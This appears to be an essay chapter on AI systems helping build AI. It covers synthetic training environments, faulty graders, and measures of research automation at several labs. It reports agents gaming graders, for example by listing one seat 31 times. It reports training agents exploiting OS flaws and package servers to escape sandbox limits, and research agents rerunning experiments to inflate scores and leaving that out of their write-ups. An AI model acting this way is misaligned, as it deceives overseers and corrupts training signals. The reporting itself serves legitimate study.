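Kimi K2 scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, which tests agents on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. That score reflects everything Moonshot did, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated bookings. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives cleaner evidence from another model, which scored 60 on the same test after training on simulated tool use alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning.

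### DeepSeek-V3.2 and the environments an agent built

A simulated environment may contradict itself, and a model that grades by reading may miss the contradiction. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek had an agent write the environment and the grader as ordinary programs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks, nearly two-thirds of them written by models.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the tasks |
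|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Internet |
| Solving problems with Python | 5,908 | Real | Internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Built by an agent | Models |

The tasks in the last row came from 1,827 environments. The agent that built them received a category, which could have been "booking a school trip to the theatre", along with a command line and a search tool. It found or generated data about performances, seats and prices and stored them in a database. It then wrote the tools as working functions. Next came a simple task, perhaps just to book 31 seats on a weekday, with a program that solves the task and another that checks a solution. For the finished theatre task, the checking program might be:

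```
def verify(booking, database):
    show  = database.performance(booking.performance)
    seats = [show.seat(number) for number in booking.seats]
    return (show.is_weekday_matinee
            and len(seats) == 31
            and all(seat.free for seat in seats)
            and any(seat.wheelchair for seat in seats)
            and sum(seat.price for seat in seats) <= 400)
```

The solving program can call the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly, so any answer it finds is one that an agent with the same tools could find. If no tool shows wheelchair spaces, for example, the builder has to add one that does. The builder keeps revising until the checking program accepts the solution. The builder then makes the task harder, first by adding the budget and then the wheelchair, and updates both programs each time.

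DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the results and kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes impossible tasks and some very hard ones. A task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of being kept, and one that it solves 0.1 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance.

In training, the model attempts each task several times. If R is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

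A = R − (average R of all attempts at the task)

Suppose three of eight attempts at the theatre task produce a valid booking and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure has an advantage of −0.375. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. (DeepSeek also adjusts the reward for length and for mixing languages.) If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so both companies looked for tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

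Agents also helped with the real environments. For software, an agent installed each project and got its tests running. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the human programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none. For web search, one agent wrote questions about obscure subjects, several others tried to answer them, and another checked the answers. The pipeline kept a question only if the intended answer was right and every other answer was wrong.

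DeepSeek tested the difficulty of its synthetic tasks on a sample of 50. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that had generated them, solved 12 per cent on the first attempt, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-5. A model can set problems that it usually fails to solve because it builds the question and answer together, whereas a solver has to search for the answer. A model can therefore help train an agent more capable than itself, at least where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

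DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone. The model improved substantially on Tau2-Bench and on two tests of tool use through the Model Context Protocol, though it hadn't trained in any of their environments. Reinforcement learning on only code and search didn't improve these scores. This is fairly good evidence that skills learned in synthetic environments transfer to new ones. However, DeepSeek used its own model to play the customers in Tau2-Bench, which may have made the test easier than dealing with real customers.

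### Training models to set the tasks

By September 2026, DeepSeek was training its model to construct tasks as well as solve them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and the model earns rewards for tasks that are difficult and have no serious flaws. For coding, one agent chooses a starting point in an existing project, plans what someone should build there and decides how to test it. Another sets up the environment and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to look for mistakes in the task. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again.

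DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and attributes essentially all its post-training gains to better tasks and environments. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 per cent of the problems in DeepSWE, a coding test, compared with 54.4 per cent for its predecessor, V4-Flash. The benchmarks can't confirm DeepSeek's explanation, because V4.1-Flash also had a different architecture and a new base model.

People still contribute, often by using the product. DeepSeek encourages employees and outside partners to work with its latest model and voluntarily send back their sessions. The pipeline then imitates the software they were using and recreates the situations in which the model failed, so that its successor can train on them.

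*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that, despite the name, is separate from Moonshot's. Its developers start from even less, automatically turning a phrase such as "flight booking" into a working environment. The model that plays the customer receives the agent's replies as user messages and responds in the assistant role. It never sees the agent's reasoning or tool use, so it can't accidentally help with them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of work towards recursive self-improvement, includes environment building in its roadmap but cautions that agents need environments to be numerous, varied and reliable.

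### Tasks that only look solvable

Environments generated by language models are often unreliable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 per cent of tasks in the model-generated web environments it examined could be completed within a set limit. Rule-based checks removed simple structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task partway through, and a single review by a language model still left many of these in place. Agents learned better in environments that had passed a fuller check, because their failures there usually came from their own mistakes rather than from faults in the environment.

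A task that fails at random may be worse than an impossible one, which wastes computing. If the theatre's booking tool sometimes crashes, a careful attempt may earn nothing while a careless one succeeds by luck, and training then favours the careless steps. *Agent World Model* (2026), whose environments can run to more than 3,000 lines of code, addresses this with a grader that combines programmed checks with a model that reads the whole attempt. The grader can return "environment error" as a separate verdict, so the agent need not be penalised for the crash.

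Several developers avoid impossible tasks by working out the solution before the task. K2-Horizon's pipeline maps which tools produce the information that other tools need, then samples a path through the map. A path from "list performances" to "show seats" to "book seats" becomes a task, and no task can require a tool that doesn't exist. *AutoGym* (2026) writes a blueprint of the valid solutions and how to check them before building the environment. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), every task comes with a program that confirms an agent can carry it out and later scores the attempts.

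### Graders that accept the wrong booking

The theatre's checking program counts 31 seat numbers but doesn't check that they are different. If the wheelchair space costs £12, an agent can list it 31 times, for £372, and earn full marks. Requiring one success in 100 attempts doesn't help, because this trick counts as a success. That rule would even keep a task that had no honest solution. If one of eight attempts uses the trick and the other seven are honest but fail, the attempt that uses it gets an advantage of 0.875, higher than any of the three honest successes in the earlier example.

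Such faults are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a command line. Three leading models, told to cheat but not shown the graders' code, fooled the graders on 409 tasks (22 per cent), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. Agents not told to cheat would probably do so less often.

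A model that grades by reading has other weaknesses. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the grading model and led it to accept wrong answers. An extra check on the style of the answers stopped this.

Researchers disagree about how a few faulty graders affect a model. Some think reinforcement learning tolerates a moderate error rate and any cheating comes from the base model, while others think training amplifies cheating from a small start. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. It found that sharing a wrong answer between problems could either suppress or amplify cheating. Developers therefore can't judge the damage well from the error rate alone. They also need to know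 whether one trick, such as repeating a seat number, works on many tasks.

Developers can look for these faults before training. Gaia2's developers take a known correct solution, change it in ways that should or shouldn't affect the grade, and check whether the grader responds correctly. In the theatre example, copying one seat number over another in a valid booking exposes the fault, because the program accepts the altered booking. DeepSeek's inspector looks for ways to cheat as part of its review, and Moonshot added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another proposal is to have a weaker model repair a grader repeatedly, on the theory that extra effort can make up for lower ability when a stronger model tries to cheat.

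*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately plants weaknesses in its environments. An environment might contain a hidden file with the answers, and a program records whether the agent opens it. This detects cheating reliably without having a model judge the agent's conduct, but only for the planted weaknesses.

### What a student inherits

An attempt that a faulty grader approves may become training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 records of coding work from the data that developers used to fine-tune the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4 per cent of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug report described. The model learned to imitate these attempts. Improving the tests later would protect future training data but wouldn't correct a model already trained on the bad examples.

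Distillation passes on habits more directly. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding and used their output to train the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a closer form of copying, in which the student makes its own attempts and more than ten teachers show how likely they would have been to write each next token. V4.1-Flash had over 40 teachers. Training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities, p, and a teacher's, q:

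D = sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p/q)

To simplify, suppose the student has apparently finished a booking and has only two options. It checks the seats again with probability 0.9 and reports success immediately with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. Training lowers D by making the student check less often. The formula ignores whether checking is a good idea, so training can make a careful student as careless as its teacher. The same can happen when a developer copies a rival's model by training on its outputs. Benchmarks would reveal a large loss of skill but might miss a slightly greater tendency to report success too soon.

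A model that grades itself can also reinforce its own preferences. Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory but let Kimi K2 weigh others against its existing preferences, which therefore became part of the reward. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own attempts at hard-to-check tasks, and DeepSeek trains both skills together. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores very robust and requires few human judgements. It could also leave blind spots in place, since a model that overlooks a repeated seat while booking will probably overlook it while grading. Moonshot retrains its grader on checkable tasks, which should help with factual errors but can do much less about matters of taste, because they have no answer to check.

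### How much agency the helper needs

The jobs in these pipelines require very different amounts of agency.

| Job | What the helping model does | Agency it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers | Assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" | Almost none |
| Grade an attempt | Reads a record and applies a rubric | Very little |
| Write tools and tasks | Completes one prompt at a time | Little, if ordinary code organises the steps |
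| Play the customer | Keeps to a role and a request | Some, for one conversation |
| Build an environment | Searches, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails | More, until the checks pass |

Even the last job needs only weak agency. The agent that built the theatre needed no goals concerning theatres after its programs worked, and it didn't decide what the finished model was for. People could probably reduce its agency further. Agent World Model generates environments in stages, because producing thousands of lines of code at once proved difficult, and ordinary code can pass the result of each stage to the next. This arrangement resembles Drexler's bounded services. DeepSeek presumably used agents because an agent that can run its own code and correct the errors saves a lot of human time.

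The student can gain agency that its helpers lack. A base model could grade the theatre bookings without pursuing any goal, and the student would still become more persistent if persistent attempts scored higher. This further supports premise 3, though again only for weak agents, since a successful booking ends the task.

These pipelines can also reward cheating. DeepSeek reports that agents in training for V4.1 frequently tried to cheat. Some exploited recently published security flaws in the operating system, and some obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages. Other agents crashed their environments by accident. DeepSeek now restricts what each sandbox can reach and counts a crash as a failed attempt. But if an agent gets past the restrictions and the inspector misses it, the attempt earns the same reward as honest work.

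## AI research by AI at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their AI development work their models do, beyond creating tasks and grading attempts at them. Both companies benefit from looking advanced, and both chose what to disclose. But only they have the code histories and usage logs, and each included findings that weaken its own main figures.

### From chatbots to coding agents

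Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's own work changed. Until 2023, staff wrote all the code and documents themselves. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting the answers into a text editor, a use close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. In 2025 coding agents began writing and editing whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

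Anthropic also counted the lines of code each engineer merged (added to the shared codebase). The daily figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for someone to paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

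The flat years matter for the deferral argument because it usually assumes that tools will speed up research first and that agents will follow as a result. At Anthropic, the line count did not visibly rise during about two years of chatbot use, and the increase came with agents. Chatbots may have helped in ways that a line count does not capture, such as explaining unfamiliar code. Still, the chart gives a company an obvious reason to go beyond tools and build agents.

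Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of labour.

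A poll in March 2026 asked 130 research staff only about projects they would have done anyway. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

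### Faster code and better guesses

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as AlphaEvolve does, except that one agent controls the whole search. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

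The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so it is unlikely to carry over to real training runs. AlphaEvolve shortened training by 1 per cent for Gemini, which experts had already tuned. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred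 the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

So the 64 per cent comes from a sample in which the person had already gone wrong. Suppose that every research decision belonged to one of these two groups, and let x be the share that were detours. The model would then beat the person more than half the time only if

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 0.68. A researcher who took a detour two times out of three would not be much of a yardstick. The judge also knew what had happened after the person's choice, while nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the suggestion had no chance to fail. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. With only 129 of them, though, a gap of 13 points is not far above what chance could produce.

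### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In May, the agents' total running time was still less than the people's working time. At eight hours per workday, the August ratio is about 25 agent-hours per person, equivalent to roughly one agent per person running day and night. Use was uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices and the heaviest tenth using more than $7,000. The ratio measures time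 rather than results, so it counts unproductive hours the same as productive ones.

OpenAI reported that agents' success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of task difficulty, measured by how long a person would need. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. An intervention might be a small correction or a change of plan. Researchers therefore could not usually hand over half a day's work and come back for the result.

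To see what agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of AI research, using a breakdown from the research group Epoch AI.

| Phase | What it covers | Who does it, by the two companies' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People; high-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | People set the goal, and agents increasingly find the method |
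| Build | Code and datasets | Agents write most of Anthropic's code, and people direct and review it |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware and serving models | Agents do much more monitoring than in January |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments and outside research | Agents help, and people judge which results to pursue |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Agents help more than in January, as in every phase |

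In January, agents mainly wrote research code and the software that supports it. They now also provide much more technical help than they did then. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

The small share of planning in the agents' output may understate how much they influence decisions. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while the experiment's code may take thousands of lines. An agent that analyses ten experiments and describes two as promising has partly chosen what the researcher will do next, but its work counts as analysis. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

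### Ninety-seven per cent and fifteen per cent

Two experiments from 2026 gave agents a whole research project, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

Anthropic ran the first, which it published in April, on a problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may need something similar if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The difficulty is that a strong model trained on a weak model's answers may learn the mistakes along with the rest. Let F be the weak supervisor's own score, C the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and S the score it reaches with some new method of supervision. The method recovers

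(S − F) / (C − F)

of the gap. If F were 60 and C were 80, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. A group of agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, about ten times the 80 hours that two people would work in a normal week. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

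More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A likely reason is that agents that run many experiments against one score find methods that suit that score and those particular models. Poor transfer would be disappointing in most research, but it is close to a failure for a method of supervision, which is meant to supervise models stronger than any that people have tested. The problem also shows up only if someone tries the method elsewhere.

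Epoch AI ran the second experiment, InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. They had to think of an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep going until they beat a strong existing method.

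Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. But the technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, and counted only the part of the technique that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

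Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they were making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above its average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but in either case a person has to check everything, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

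Stronger models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, so it tested them too. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. No model matched the original, including Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So these agents struggled to make a known idea work, as well as to come up with it.

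The 97 and the 15 are measured against very different human standards, so they don't show that agents are excellent at one kind of research and poor at the other. One standard is two researchers' work over one week, which is an ordinary attempt. The other is a paper with a large improvement, which somebody selected from many attempts, most of them unpublished. Two people given a week on InnovationEval might well have scored close to zero.

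Some of the difference is probably real, though. In the weak-to-strong study, a group of agents could try many ideas and see clearly which ones scored better. A full training run is slower and noisier, so an agent learns less from each trial and has to choose its trials well, which Anthropic finds people still do better. In both cases, supervision also required people to do further work of their own, which showed that the agents' research was weaker than their numbers suggested.

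### How much faster the research goes

None of these measurements shows how much faster the models themselves improve. To find out, a small team from METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team looked at test results for released and unreleased models, staffing, surveys, and the growth of computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Without that help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The doubling is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code or the fourfold increase in output,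 as Amdahl's law would predict.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the test results and falling to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

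The blogger nostalgebraist offered a competing explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, responding to METR's assessment by comparing companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't yet good enough. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may simply have come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, made a year later.

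This fits the public data well, and METR partly allows for it. According to Lorica, METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, and its 80 per cent figure refers to the more recent acceleration. METR also saw internal figures on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not have access to. Those figures are not public, so the disagreement is hard to settle from outside.

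The companies' latest models were strong enough to raise the question of formal safety limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The fall in pretraining loss

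In late November, Pachocki (2026) provided a second kind of evidence by publishing OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text.

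*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in six months as it did in the previous three and a half years.

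If AI caused this, it would be striking evidence for the deferral argument's second premise in the part of development that uses the most computing power. But we can't tell the cause from the curve alone. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation based only on public information. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, people had accumulated improvements and computing power that OpenAI could not use until it solved its pretraining problems, after which it used them in quick succession. The timing fits. A backlog like this can be used up only once, so a few more models should show whether the steep line continues.

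Loss is also a poor measure of how good a model is as an agent. It leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. A company could therefore build much stronger agents while the loss curve stayed flat, or produce a much better predictor without making its agents any more persistent.

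### Why people left the loop

Researchers could in principle have kept AI as a tool, reviewing each piece of work before asking for the next. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains why two researchers stopped supervising AI step by step. Both work on optimisation and physical science at Purdue University and had built their own AI research tools. In 2026 they gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, some papers, computing tools and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and the agents checked their work by proof or computation where they could.

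The agents succeeded where the earlier tools had not. Within weeks they produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, and they have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. The work was mostly theoretical, which suits agents because a computer can check a proof and a calculation costs little. Research on large AI models requires slow, expensive experiments, so keeping people involved delays it less.

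The agents could produce results without the delay of human oversight that Gwern described, but deciding which results to believe still involved that delay. Human review similarly became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This improves safety, but it also hands part of the supervision to the kind of system that needs supervising. Anthropic made the change to speed up the slowest part of the work, without ever having to decide to give up tool AIs.

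These agents are still weakly agentic, since people set their goals and often interrupt them. But they are now very different from the tool Karnofsky described, and keeping research under closer human control would probably have meant giving up most of the increase since 2024. Individual researchers can choose to work under closer control, but a company would find it much harder if its competitors had not done the same.

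### Four forecasts from the same evidence

People who study these developments disagree about where they lead. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four views held among the participants.

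In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero. In the "fizzle" picture, AI also takes over the research, but further advances become so hard to find that progress levels off. In a third picture, based on Amdahl's law, some tasks resist automation and limit the overall pace. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but people keep finding that it requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

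Figures on how much code Claude writes, or how many hours OpenAI's agents work, are not enough to distinguish an explosion from a fizzle, because the outcome also depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose that each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous generation did. If each new generation takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, the time between generations shrinks by about 13 per cent every round, because 1.3/1.5 is about 0.87. If each takes 1.8 times as much, the time grows by 20 per cent.

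In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the doubling at Anthropic to reassess a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. For the second step, the doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but computing power could still run short later. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but has only moderately raised his estimate of how likely an explosion is to follow. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the doubling is weaker evidence about AI labour and stronger evidence about how much progress was available from reinforcement learning.

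Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not bring the two sides together, because each can explain away what the other finds important. If someone who expects slow progress points out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models only lack the right software. If the second person points to the growing share of automated tasks, the first can answer that these are the easiest to specify and check. The two experiments of 2026 can be disputed in the same way. An optimist about automation can say that last year's models would have done far worse on InnovationEval. A sceptic can say that the weak-to-strong agents had a clear score to aim for, which real research rarely provides.

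The workshop report suggests tracking AI's progress up a ladder of research tasks, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Anthropic's test of the next research step and InnovationEval now give some information about having ideas, where agents are improving but unreliable. Nobody has a comparable test of strategy, such as deciding which research programme deserves a year of a company's computing power. Toner and colleagues think evidence about the highest rungs may appear only shortly before AI can do the whole job.

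Participants also disagreed about whether a system able to do AI research would be good at almost everything else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need new data and slow trial and error in each field, because even the best experts can't work out everything by thinking. If the second group is right, a laboratory could fully automate its research department some time before its systems had large effects elsewhere. Governments could use that time to respond if someone outside the company knew about the automation.

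## Research automation outside the leading laboratories

The fourth premise of the deferral argument, that nothing stops the building of agents in time, depends heavily on the number of possible builders. If Anthropic and OpenAI held back, other developers might obtain the same capacity for automated research and continue the work. Some parts of that capacity have spread very widely, but others have hardly spread.

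### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines that lets an agent run small AI experiments. Garry's List describes its three main files. The first never changes. The second contains the code that trains a small language model, which the agent may edit. The third is a page of plain text in which a person tells the agent how to do the research. The agent changes the training code, trains a model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again.

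The score measures how well the model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte. If the average loss per token is L and a token averages b bytes, the score is

L / (b × ln 2)

A loss of 2.8 with four-byte tokens is about 1 bit per byte, and lower is better. Dividing by the length of the text makes the comparison fair between models that split text into tokens differently.

All this runs on a single Nvidia graphics processor, which completes 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. The user also has to supply the agent, by renting one from a company or running an open-weight model. Because the time limit is fixed, the search finds whatever works best in five minutes on that particular chip, so people with different hardware can't compare results. The search will also discard changes that help only in longer training. As with the repeated runs in InnovationEval, keeping the best of 100 noisy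 scores exaggerates the gain.

People took up Autoresearch quickly. legost.in's *autoresearch* counted 12,439 forks (copies made to use or modify) by 10 June. According to Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch*, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran it overnight on his own model and said the validation score improved by 19 per cent. That is a large gain for one night, but its size depends on how well the model had been tuned beforehand.

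*An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes a system that adds two levels to a loop like Karpathy's. After every five experiments, the second level reviews the record and freezes settings that the agent has repeatedly changed without success. The third level, which runs less often, researches a new search method, writes it in Python and inserts it into the running loop. All three levels use the same DeepSeek model. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, someone outside the leading laboratories would not need a company's permission to build an automated researcher that revises its own methods.

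A person may not even need Karpathy's code. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many. The resulting model was still poor, which Conitzer attributes to scale. One autoresearch experiment uses a twelfth of a chip-hour, while a training run on 100,000 chips for 60 days uses 144 million chip-hours, about 1.7 billion times as much.

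### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, reported in September 2026 that an "Infra Agent" based on its GLM-5.3 model had done much of the engineering needed to run one of its newest models, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The agent found bottlenecks, proposed remedies and wrote some of the code. Wallstreetcn's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* reports that the chips were carrying all of GLM-5.3-Flash's traffic two weeks after the model first ran on them, and that the system's throughput rose 3.2-fold in that time.

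iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) gives an account by Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, of what had held the agent back. It rarely got stuck because it couldn't write code. More often it didn't know why performance had got worse. A message that throughput has fallen by 20 per cent doesn't reveal which part of the system is at fault, and a full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built tools that answer narrower questions: whether a calculation is correct, where the time goes, and which option wins under which conditions. With these, the agent traced one delay through two programming languages to a lock that the software failed to release. Fixing it cut the cost of moving stored data between machines from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

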